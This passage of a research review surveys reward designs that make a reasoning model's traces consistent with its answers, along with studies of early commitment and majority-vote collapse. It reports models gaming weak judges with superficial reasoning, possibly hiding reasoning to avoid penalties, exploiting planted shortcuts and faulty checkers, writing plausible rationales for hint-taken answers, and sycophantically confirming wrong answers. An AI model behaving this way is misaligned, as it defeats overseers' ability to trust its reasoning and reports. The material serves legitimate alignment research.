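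The shuffle therefore detects traces that name a letter without identifying the option. It can miss the traffic cone problem, because a model that ignores its trace and relies on the picture both times will answer "traffic cone" twice and receive the full score.

ACRE improves most clearly on judged consistency, the measure it trains for. It scores 3.1 points above plain GRPO but only 0.5 points above the SFT model. Human experts checked 50 MMVU responses per model and found 43 consistent after SFT, 41 after GRPO and 43 after ACRE, but this sample is too small to confirm or rule out such small differences.

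Accuracy improved by an average of 2.2 points across three video tests. Huang and colleagues compared different reward values by their accuracy on MMVU, one of the three, so the gain may be overstated. The second answer adds little computation because the model doesn't have to write a new trace. In one comparison, it raised training time from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours.

### CORA: a small model as judge

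Cao and colleagues trained a separate model to judge consistency. They collected about 719,000 responses from four models at different stages of GRPO training and had GPT-5 label them. They used a sample of about 90,000 to train and test ModernBERT-large, a small text classifier. Given the question, the trace and the answer, the classifier estimates the probability that the trace supports the answer. A trace with no definite conclusion counts as inconsistent.

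The classifier matched GPT-5's label on 87% of held-out responses. It did best on visual puzzles (97%) and worst on maths (81%), where it missed about a quarter of the inconsistent responses.

If the software simply added the judge's score to the reward for a right answer, the score could take over the update whenever the answers in a group were equally good. CORA avoids this by calculating two advantages, each with its own mean and standard deviation, and then combining them:

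A = α × A(correctness and format) + β × A(consistency)

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, α is 1, while β is 0.5 for maths and puzzles and 0.05 for spatial questions. Suppose four responses all have the right format, and β is 0.5:

| Answer | Judge's score | Advantage if the rewards are summed | CORA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.16 | −0.5 |
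| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.41 | −1.5 |

Summing the rewards scores a right answer with a bad trace almost the same as a wrong answer with a matching trace, while CORA keeps their scores well apart. If all four answers were right, the summed rewards would give advantages of 1 and −1, and CORA would give 0.5 and −0.5.

Cao and colleagues also multiply the judge's score by a weight that, on some tasks, shrinks during training. Under the printed formula, the weight has almost no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. It matters only because training drops the consistency reward once the weight falls below 0.05. On spatial questions, the weight starts at 0.3 and halves every 40 steps, so the reward lasts about 103 steps.

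These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each cell gives accuracy first and then the share of inconsistent responses:

| Test | GRPO | Summed rewards | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial) | 77.8% / 8.1% | 76.1% / 1.2% | 78.2% / 7.4% |
| MathVision | 13.0% / 15.8% | 14.1% / 10.6% | 17.0% / 8.3% |
| MathVista | 67.9% / 9.9% | 68.1% / 0.5% | 69.3% / 6.5% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% / 16.3% | 75.3% / 0.6% | 76.6% / 3.4% |
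| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% / 12.5% | 30.8% / 3.3% | 31.8% / 2.5% |

Summing the rewards nearly eliminated inconsistency on three tests but gave lower accuracy than CORA on all five. Across all four models and five tests, CORA reduced inconsistency in 17 of 20 cases and raised accuracy in 15. Small models often write reasoning traces with too little content to support any answer, and CORA worked least well on the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B. That model's accuracy on MathVision fell from 15.4% to 11.7%, and its inconsistency rose from 47.0% to 54.8%.

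With CORA, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses on PuzzleVQA that had a right answer but a trace that didn't support it fell from 12.9% to 2.9%. The total share of right answers rose by only about 1 percentage point, so CORA seems to have changed the traces behind right answers much more than the answers themselves.

The traffic cone is an example of such a change. After CORA training, the model made almost the same observations, including that the cone looked smaller and that the trailer stood further back, but concluded that the cone was closer. The trace and the answer matched. The judge reads only text, so it can't check the observations against the picture.

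When Cao and colleagues used a larger judge, GPT-4o-mini, to score consistency during training on spatial questions, both inconsistency and accuracy were lower than with their own judge. Inconsistency was 6.0% compared with 7.4%, and accuracy was 75.3% compared with 78.2%. The model gave more wrong answers that its reasoning supported.

### Comparing what the checks miss

The designs respond differently to the same mistakes. The entries below follow from their reward rules, and the ACRE column shows only ACRE's addition:

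| Response to the cone question | GRPO-CARE | ACRE | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace supports the trailer, answer is the cone | No bonus if the other right answers have much better traces | 1 if the model ignores the trace twice | Low score |
| Trace and answer both choose the trailer | No bonus | 0.3 if the model repeats the answer | High score |
| Trace says only "the answer is A", answer is the cone | Probably a bonus | 0.9 if the model copies the letter | Probably a high score |
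| Trace invents a detail that supports the cone | Probably a bonus | Probably 1 | High score |

None of them reliably catches the invented detail, because a false premise can support a correct answer. CORA also rewards consistency when the answer is wrong, although its separate reward for correctness favors right answers.

A developer can prevent this by multiplying the rewards. *MOCC-R1* (2026), a method for training models to write counsellors' replies, uses

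reward = quality × [α + (1 − α) × consistency]

with both scores between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, an excellent reply earns 1 when its reasoning is fully consistent and 0.5 when it is fully inconsistent. A reply with no quality earns nothing, however well its reasoning fits.

Sun and colleagues' method, Rita, adds a product to the separate rewards. It replaces the model's box with the known one and measures s, the average probability of the known answer after the trace. The reward, apart from format, is

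overlap + s + (overlap − 0.1) × s

where the overlap between the model's box and the right one runs from 0 to 1. A perfect box earns 2.71 if s is 0.9 and 1.19 if s is 0.1. Without the product, the two rewards would be 1.9 and 1.1, so the product makes a supportive trace worth much more. It does little about the opposite mismatch. A box that misses completely after a good trace (s = 0.9) earns 0.81 with the product and 0.9 without it.

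### Weak judges and vague reasoning

Any model that scores traces can make mistakes, and reinforcement learning will favour traces that exploit them. Lin and colleagues studied this problem using law and medicine exam questions. Their method, CLARITY, uses a general-purpose model to read each trace and list the options it supports. The response loses a point if the list differs from the final answer, or if the trace reaches no clear conclusion.

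This judge needs no legal or medical knowledge, but it does need good reading comprehension. Measured against DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters caught 21% of inconsistencies, compared with 40% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 94% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When Lin and colleagues trained a model with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the model learned to write simple, superficial reasoning that the judge could easily parse.

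Even the 7-billion-parameter judge was not enough by itself. When it was used from the start, responses became much shorter, and more of them discussed the options only in general terms, which left fewer statements that could contradict the answer. Lin and colleagues suspect that the model may also hide complex reasoning to avoid penalties, which would make its traces less useful for oversight.

The remedy has two stages. In the first, the model trains on 500 questions and earns a reward for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is right. This teaches it to state verdicts that the judge can check. In the second stage, discussing the options one at a time is optional again, the consistency penalty applies, and the model earns a point only if it selects exactly the right set of options. General discussions became more common again during this stage, then levelled off.

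When Lin and colleagues replaced the judge with a fixed rule that looked for verdicts by matching text patterns, accuracy fell by 11.4%, and the model wrote short responses that fitted the patterns.

The full method also breaks easy questions into separate statements and recombines them into harder ones. The table separates the two parts:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Law, accuracy | Law, consistency | Medicine, accuracy | Medicine, consistency |
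|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 92.3% | 49.4% | 88.7% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 69.3% | 63.6% | 81.3% |
| Two stages | 56.3% | 93.8% | 62.3% | 89.3% |
| Two stages and recombined questions | 56.4% | 94.1% | 66.2% | 89.5% |

The two stages restored consistency but slightly lowered accuracy, and the improvement in medicine came from the recombined questions. Lin and colleagues report a 7.5% gain in "final accuracy" in their abstract, but by that measure an answer is right only if its trace is also consistent. Ordinary accuracy, averaged over law and medicine, rose from 61.1% to 61.3%.

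DeepSeek-V3 also produced the consistency scores, and its verdicts correlated at only 0.61 with those of a human reader. The difference between 69.3% and 94.1% is probably too large to come from the judge's errors alone, but the exact figures are uncertain.

### When misleading hints enter the training data

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to be both consistent and hard to mislead. They call consistency "faithfulness", by which they mean only that the answer matches the trace, not that the trace shows how the model reached that answer.

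With plain GRPO, accuracy on visual questions rose while consistency tended to fall. Zhao and colleagues then rewarded an answer only when it was right and the reasoning trace supported it, which helped preserve consistency.

Other runs included hints in 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Each hint was a caption or the opening lines of a reasoning trace, and it was right half the time. Training with these hints made the model much better at resisting misleading captions but did not stop the decline in consistency.

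Combining the two methods failed. The model learned the easy strategy of following correct hints but did not learn to tell them from misleading ones.

The reward rule may explain this. Suppose a trace opens with the false statement that the right side of a bus faces the camera. Under the plain reward, the model can earn a point by ignoring the trace and giving the right answer, but under the combined reward it must also correct the false statement in writing. The combined reward therefore stops rewarding many correct answers to questions with misleading hints, but still rewards the easy ones, where the model only has to follow a correct hint.

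Tests of existing models fit this explanation. Of five openly available models trained with reinforcement learning, those that best resisted false openings were the least consistent, because they often gave the right answer without correcting the reasoning trace. Closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more accurate when given the same false openings and much more consistent. A model can therefore resist false openings and remain consistent, although Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base model must already be able to tell good evidence from bad.

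### Why consistency and agreement can move separately

None of these studies measured agreement between initial and refined answers. Consistency can't be used as a substitute measure because either property can hold without the other, as the apples example showed.

A model's reasoning may fail to support its final answer even when that answer usually matches its direct-mode answer. Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning of the five open models with a short, empty remark. In 23 of 25 comparisons, accuracy changed by less than 2.3 points, and in the other two it rose by more than 5. Similar accuracy doesn't establish agreement, but if a model's answers hardly depend on its traces, they probably often match its direct-mode answers, even when the traces support different ones.

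A reward for consistency could then raise or lower agreement. If the model starts to follow its traces, its refined answers may differ more often from its initial ones. If it instead writes traces to justify an answer it has already chosen, consistency and agreement will both be high. GRPO-CARE, ACRE and CORA could reward either change, because they score only the trace and the answer after it, not the initial answer. A developer who uses one of them to increase agreement would have to test the model in direct mode before and after training to find out whether it worked.

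## When agreement means the reasoning no longer corrects anything

If a model's refined answer always matches its initial one, its reasoning never corrects a mistake. This is harmless when the initial answers are right, but a serious problem when many of them are wrong. Even at an agreement rate of 95%, the reasoning could still be correcting half of the model's errors.

### How many errors reasoning can still correct

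Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, studied content filters that write out their reasoning before deciding whether a text is harmful. Na concludes that if a filter's verdict after reasoning matches its first verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, the reasoning overturns a wrong first verdict with probability at most ε.

This holds for the joint probability, which is the chance that a text gets a wrong first verdict and that the reasoning then changes it:

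P(first verdict wrong and changed) ≤ P(changed) ≤ ε

But the chance that the reasoning corrects a verdict that is already wrong can be much higher:

P(changed, given that the first verdict is wrong) ≤ ε / P(first verdict wrong)

Suppose a filter gives verdicts on 1,000 texts, gets 100 of them wrong at first, and changes 50 verdicts after reasoning, so ε is 5%. If all 50 were wrong at first, the reasoning corrects half of the errors and accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. If all 50 were right, accuracy falls to 85%. If the reasoning changes 5% of the right verdicts and 5% of the wrong ones, accuracy falls to 86%, because 45 right verdicts become wrong and only 5 wrong ones become right.

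Na also argues that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the initial errors remain after reasoning, which would be at least 95 of the 100 here. That is true only if the reasoning changes at most 5% of the wrong verdicts. Without this assumption, the agreement rate guarantees only that at least 50 remain.

### What the content filters did

Na estimated ε by having a filter reason about each text several times and taking the majority verdict. The verdict changed on 5.08% of the texts. Like majority voting, this method compares reasoned verdicts only with one another, so it doesn't measure agreement with an initial answer.

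Na also trained a probe on the filter's activations when it gave its verdict and applied the probe to earlier points in the trace. The probe's confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the trace and at the end. The first measurement came after the filter had begun its trace, and if the figures are averages, rises in confidence on some texts could have cancelled falls on others.

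A training comparison gives better evidence that the reasoning added little. Na trained one version of Llama-3.2-1B to reason before giving a verdict and another to give only the verdict, each on 127,465 examples. The average F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that generates no text, scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation.

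This comparison of scores doesn't measure ε either, but it shows that reasoning didn't improve accuracy on these tests. The filters learned to reason from written examples, so the result may not apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

### How far a first estimate should move

Probability theory offers a standard for how a model should revise its estimates. A first estimate is well calibrated if, for example, the answers that it gives a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. If the later estimates for those same questions are well calibrated too, they must also average 70%. Write b₀ for the first estimate and b₁ for the later one:

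average of b₁, given b₀ = b₀

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Individual estimates should change, but nobody should be able to predict from the first estimate that they will rise or fall on average.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a 70% chance before reasoning about a yes-or-no question. In 60% of such cases, reasoning raises the estimate to 90%, and in the other 40%, reasoning lowers it to 40%. The average estimate after reasoning is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. The estimate rises more often than it falls, but the falls are larger, so the average change is zero.

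A model that follows these estimates answers "yes" at first and switches to "no" when the estimate drops to 40%. Its initial answers are right 70% of the time, and its refined answers are right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78% of the time. The two agree in 60% of cases. Making the model always keep its initial answer would raise agreement to 100% but lower refined accuracy to 70%.

Suppose the estimate rises to 90% after every trace, but "yes" is still right only 70% of the time. The rise is entirely predictable, and the later estimate is 20 points too high.

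The standard therefore supports training a model's first estimate towards the average of its later ones, but not training the later estimates to stay close to the first.

Statisticians usually apply the standard to new evidence, whereas a reasoning trace adds no facts to the question and only works out what follows from it. The argument about averages still holds, because it depends only on how often the answers are right. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same standard to a series of answers that a model generates, and notes that meeting it guarantees the model's estimates eventually settle.

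### Testing whether revisions are predictable

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this standard into a measurement. They fit a straight line that predicts the change in a model's estimate from the estimate before it:

change = M × earlier estimate + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score means that reasoning tends to raise high estimates and lower low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if reasoning moves one estimate from 80% to 86% and another from 20% to 14%, the changes differ by 12 points and the starting estimates by 60, so M is 12/60, or 0.2.

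They tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated how strongly each step supported a claim. Testing each model on each kind of question with three system prompts gave 54 combinations for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the score was positive in 51 of them.

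The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.037 means that an estimate of 90% moves about 1.5 percentage points further upwards in a step than an estimate of 50%. This difference is small but can add up over a long trace. Telling the models to think critically barely helped. On forecasts, the combinations with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, but the study did not establish this for papers. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, had positive scores in all nine of its combinations, though He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained this way.

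*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in measuring beliefs distort this score. Suppose a model's estimate stays at 60%, but the judge reads it as 50% or 70% at random. The next reading averages 60% either way, so the estimate seems to fall after a reading of 70% and rise after a reading of 50%. The slope is −1, although the model never changed its estimate.

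Such errors make a model seem to change its position too readily. If the judge's errors at different steps are independent, they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and they may have hidden some of the entrenchment.

After correcting for these errors, Akke and colleagues found the opposite problem in their own tests. Five models planned batches of experiments on proteins, catalysts and other materials, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. All five overreacted to new results, especially those from the first batch. The models in the earlier study had mostly reasoned about information they already had, which may explain the difference. A model that overreacts would do better if it changed its answers less, so more agreement could be an improvement.

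### Confidence that is high from the start

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, looked for early commitment in individual traces. They cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and had the model answer several times at each point. They measured the model's confidence at each point as the share of these answers that matched its final answer.

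They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between confidence and position in the trace. The correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every point and near 0 if confidence shows no trend. They called a trace prematurely confident if the correlation was below 0.4. This measure ignores the size of the rise, so a trace whose confidence climbs steadily from 90% to 100% counts as gradual, even though the model favoured the same answer throughout. A second measure that accounts for the size classified more than 87% of the traces the same way.

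Another model, o3-mini, checked each trace for flaws such as misread questions, contradictions and unsupported conclusions. The table combines results from two 32-billion-parameter models:

| Questions | Flaws per trace, prematurely confident | Flaws per trace, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
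| MuSR (long stories and puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The link between premature confidence and flawed reasoning is strong for commonsense questions and weak for science and long stories. On the commonsense questions, it also appears among correct answers, where o3-mini found flaws in 12.5% of the prematurely confident traces and 3.7% of the gradual ones, with the cutoff at 0.5.

The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the trace. One question asked which idea James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might not like. The model wrote that James would probably favour a "control model", but its discussion of the options didn't lead to its final answer, "manual". At every point in the trace, at least 92% of the forced answers were already "manual". Early commitment can therefore make the answer less consistent with the reasoning, because the model keeps its answer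 regardless of what it writes in the trace.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which reasoning could fail to correct an initial answer. The opening words of a trace favour one hypothesis, and each later token is more likely to support what the text already contains. Confidence then grows with the length of the trace, while accuracy depends mostly on the opening. The paper's experiment gives this little support. Llama-3.1-8B repeated some confident mistakes on a set of 47 trick questions, but its calibration error fell as the reasoning limit rose from about 128 tokens to about 2,048.

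### Rewarding a gradual rise

Gai and colleagues changed GRPO to favour traces in which confidence builds up. During training, they cut each trace at six points instead of eleven, and measured the share c of forced answers that matched the known solution rather than the model's final answer. They then adjusted the response's advantage A:

new advantage = A − η × (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

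Here c₁ comes before any reasoning and c₆ after all of it, and η sets how strong the adjustment is. The method needs the same answer key as ordinary GRPO with a verifiable reward, although Gai and colleagues describe it as free of external labels. It does not require labels for individual reasoning steps.

With η at 1, the formula gives these adjustments:

| Forced answers at the six points | Change in advantage |
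|---|---|
| Right at all six | 0 |
| Share right rises evenly from 0% to 100% | +0.7 |
| Wrong at the first three, right at the last three | +0.9 |
| Right only at the end | +0.5 |
| Right at the first three, wrong at the last three | −0.9 |
| Wrong at all six | 0 |

This formula doesn't penalise a trace that points to the right answer from the beginning, but such a trace misses the bonus for a later rise. CoVo, by contrast, favours a trace that points to the same answer throughout.

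The adjustment doesn't directly train the model to give worse initial answers. All responses to the same question have the same c₁ apart from sampling noise, because none has any reasoning at that point, and adding the same amount to every advantage barely changes the average update. The later points do affect the update. They reward a trace for making progress after its early part, but they could also reward one that delays its useful steps.

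These are the accuracies after training. For AIME 2025, the figures are the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts:

| Test | Model | GRPO | With gradual-confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easier | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Countdown, harder | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard maths problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |
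| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.7% | 43.3% |

In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, it can reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524 with (467 + 524) − 55. On the harder version, accuracy rose by 42.0 points, to 3.2 times its previous level, and the share of flawed traces fell from 93.5% to 45.5%.

In that experiment, the reward favoured gradual progress in correct responses and gave some incorrect responses credit for reaching the right answer partway through. When Gai and colleagues applied the reward only to correct responses, accuracy still rose by 24.0 points, so a large part of the gain doesn't depend on partial credit. The baseline was also unusually weak. Even with 128 attempts per problem, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only 24.0% of the harder problems, hardly more than with one attempt. Part of the 42-point gain may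 come from helping the model out of a strategy it was stuck on.

The AIME result is much less certain. The test has 30 problems, so a rise of 6.6 points means 13 problems solved instead of 11.

Gai and colleagues attribute the larger gains on hard tasks to two properties. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate a model is when its confidence rises gradually. They estimated it by training one model to build confidence gradually and another to become confident prematurely. Reasoning accessibility is how often the model writes traces with gradually rising confidence early in training. On hard problems, a model may need such traces but rarely write them, so ordinary GRPO has few to reinforce.

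They also found that larger untrained models were more often prematurely confident on chemistry questions, and suggest that larger models therefore gain more from the method. The gains on science questions fit this only loosely. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 4.1 points, the 4-billion model 2.9 and the 8-billion model 5.8.

### Whether the trace affects the answer

Training with rewards for correct answers doesn't ensure that a model uses its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this directly. (They are a different group from the one that distilled System 2 methods into immediate answers.) They cut a trace of T tokens after each token and recorded pₖ, the probability that the model gives its final answer after the first k tokens. The causal importance of reasoning is

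CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. If the probability is 0.95 throughout, CIR is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.95 from then on, CIR is about 0.22 with natural logarithms.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on 40 separate tasks, such as geometry problems, number puzzles and matrix operations. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. In many cases, the model became more accurate while its answers depended less on the reasoning it wrote.

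They then trained the model again on the same tasks to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had scored low both on CIR and on a test of whether another model could work out the answer from it, the model trained to answer directly was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate.

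Adding CIR to the reward raised CIR without lowering accuracy, but didn't reliably raise accuracy. A higher CIR doesn't prove that the reasoning corrects more mistakes, since CIR also rises if the model gets worse at answering from a partial trace.

SFT on good examples helped more. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model on reasoning traces from o3-mini before reinforcement learning. With 64 traces, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. With the larger sets, final accuracy was roughly 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% without them. Better reasoning evidently could help on these tasks, even though the model's own reasoning had been of little use.

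### Detecting early commitment without an answer key

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used early confidence to detect shortcuts. This group is separate from those that built CoVo and the search-ranking model. Their method, ConfLens, forces an answer after each reasoning step and measures the entropy of the next token's probabilities. Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread across many tokens. ConfLens converts the entropy into a confidence score and takes the area under the score's curve, so a trace with high early confidence gets a large area. It needs no answer key because the score doesn't depend on which answer the model favours.

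The experiments used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, prompts stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular number. In the second, models learned during reinforcement learning that the question's index number was the answer. In the third, models trained with a faulty checker that accepted any multiple of 5. A response counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the faulty checker.

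The F1 scores for detecting shortcuts in Qwen2.5-3B's maths responses were:

| Shortcut | GPT-4o reads the trace | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Answer as index number | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |

TRACE, an earlier method that samples repeated answers from partial traces, did about as well as ConfLens on two of the shortcuts but took 3.82 seconds per question, compared with 0.35 for ConfLens. Reading the trace worked worst, because the models often wrote plausible reasoning for an answer they had taken from the hint. Asking the models to rate their own confidence did worse than chance on two of the three shortcuts.

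These results come from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and from shortcuts that the researchers planted. The researchers also chose difficult maths questions, which a model is unlikely to answer correctly without reasoning. On easy questions, early confidence may only mean that the model can do so, and the same detector would probably raise more false alarms.

### Where an early answer is good enough

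Early commitment does little harm if the first answer is already reliable. If a model's initial answers are right 98% of the time, even perfect reasoning can raise accuracy by only 2 points, and poor reasoning can lower it. The content filters partly fit this description, since reasoning didn't make them more accurate, though they were far from perfect. Na suggests that most of the filters' decisions need only one step, and expects reasoning to help more with policies that combine several rules or require the filter to look something up.

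The results from Yu and colleagues only partly support this reply. On tasks where the trace hardly affected the answer, training the model to answer directly worked just as well. But on eight such tasks, a few good examples made reasoning much more useful. A developer can compare direct and reasoned accuracy to learn whether the model's current reasoning helps, but better reasoning might help even where the current reasoning doesn't.

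Average accuracy can also hide important failures. A filter might be right about nearly all ordinary messages but wrong about most messages in an unfamiliar dialect, where reconsidering its first verdict matters most. A trace written after the model has settled on an answer can also mislead someone who reads it as an explanation. Na notes that a written rationale can be worth producing for an operator who audits decisions, but this requires the rationale to match the decision, and in the example about James it did not.

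Rewards for early agreement make the most sense for tasks such as simple classification, perception and commonsense questions, when tests show that direct answers are about as accurate as reasoned ones. Rewards for gradual confidence make more sense for problems with many dependent steps, such as competition maths and the harder Countdown puzzles. The gradual reward was less useful on the easier Countdown puzzles, where it added only 2.2 points.

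A developer might be able to use a different reward for each mode, rewarding direct answers for being correct and longer responses for progress during the trace. The reward for direct answers would improve the initial answer without rewarding the refined answer for repeating it. None of these studies tested that combination, and training one mode could still change the other.

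## How agreement rewards can be gamed or entrench errors

A reward for agreement can raise the agreement rate without improving either answer. The model may become certain of a mistake that both answers share, repeat a fault from its refined answers in its initial ones, copy its first answer or make it worse, or write reasoning that satisfies a judge. Researchers have tested remedies, with mixed results.

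### Becoming certain of a shared mistake

A model rewarded for matching its consensus label earns full reward for giving the same wrong answer every time, and PaceReasoner's confidence weight doesn't prevent this.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what such rewards do over many updates. (This is a different group from the one that introduced the Martingale Score.) Suppose the majority answer has probability p, and a response earns 1 point for giving it. Training weighs this reward against a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the model as it was before the update. The best trade-off gives the majority answer a new probability of

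p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β). A real update also raises these odds, but by a smaller factor.

Suppose a model answers the apples question with 27 in 40% of its responses and with 9 in 35%. If β is 1 and each round reaches the best trade-off, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | 27 (wrong) | 9 (right) | Other answers |
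|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. If 9 had started at 40% and 27 at 35%, the same training would have taught the model to answer 9, which is correct. He et al. call this process sharpening, and they show that rewards for low entropy or high confidence work similarly. These rewards help if the model tends to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and otherwise they do harm.

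According to their theorem, the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the majority never changes and the probability rises at every update. Those conditions aren't enough, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. The result does hold if every round reaches the best trade-off, as in the table, and drift is measured from the latest model. If drift were measured from the starting model instead, the probability of 27 in the example would level off at 64%. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, however, that limit would be practically 100%.

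In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with a majority reward and once with a reward based on known answers. At first, the model trained with the majority reward scored as well as or better than the other on three competition tests. Later, its responses agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. The researchers then varied the temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of responses for five rewards based on the model's own signals. Nearly every setting eventually failed, even the most stable ones after roughly 1,000 steps.

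They also trained the model on one problem at a time, rewarding it for low entropy. On 22 of 25 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

### Remedies for shared mistakes

The model stayed stable for all 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but failed when trained on 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a maths competition, raised accuracy on those problems and on another competition, AIME 2024. He and colleagues suggest that training on a few questions changes the model only locally. In their measurements, the model trained on 512 problems drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

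Training on just 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong still somewhat improved performance on AIME 2024. A small training set therefore seems to protect the model's general ability, but it doesn't correct the answers to the training questions.

A short trial run can help a developer judge whether a model suits reinforcement learning. He et al. trained seven models with the majority reward and recorded the step at which the reward's accuracy fell below 1%. The model that failed first, after 34 steps, gained only 0.42 points on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with known answers. The one that lasted longest, 383 steps, gained 17.08 points. The paper calls this test label-free, but the test as defined compares the rewards with known answers.

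*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme failure in which models gave the same final answer to every question in a batch. Such a model agrees with itself perfectly, so every advantage is zero and GRPO can't undo the failure.

Their method, OM-GRPO, keeps a consensus reward but doesn't update the tokens of the final answer. A response earns the share of the group's answers that match its own, so the answers 9, 27, 27 and 3 earn 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The model also reads pairs of its reasoning traces and gives a short answer after each pair, which adds votes at little cost. Only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer receive updates. The average scores on nine tests were:

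| Model | Before training | Majority reward | OM-GRPO | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

OM-GRPO performed nearly as well as training with known answers and didn't collapse. Its practical advantage over the majority reward may be larger than the table shows, because Ye and colleagues reported results for collapsing models from their best point in training, which a developer without known answers couldn't identify.

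OM-GRPO still rewards a wrong consensus. The model could also learn to write the popular answer in the last line of its reasoning, which receives updates. OM-GRPO can't train answers in direct mode, because an answer-only response has almost no tokens left to update.

A check that is easier than the task gives a more independent reward. In experiments by He and colleagues, models solved Countdown puzzles and then judged their own solutions in response to a separate prompt. Checking whether an expression equals the target is much easier than finding one that does. Both models became more accurate than they did with an entropy reward. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%. This method suits puzzles and code better than questions whose answers are as hard to check as to find.

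### Carrying a fault into the first answer

Training the first answer to match the refined one assumes that the refined answer is a good example. To test what happens when it isn't, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models specific faults and then applied seven methods that train a model to be consistent.

In their draft-and-refine method, the model writes a draft, then refines it when asked for an improved version. SFT then trains the model to give the refined answer to the original question, without the draft. Shi and colleagues used a similar step, but only for second attempts that had earned a reward, whereas this method doesn't check whether the refined answer is better. It also doesn't use reinforcement learning, so GRPO might have different effects.

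The models had four kinds of fault:

- **Sycophancy.** About 20 training examples showed the model confirming users' correct answers to greatest common divisor problems. The model then also tended to confirm wrong answers, such as 8 for the numbers 48 and 18, where the right answer is 6.
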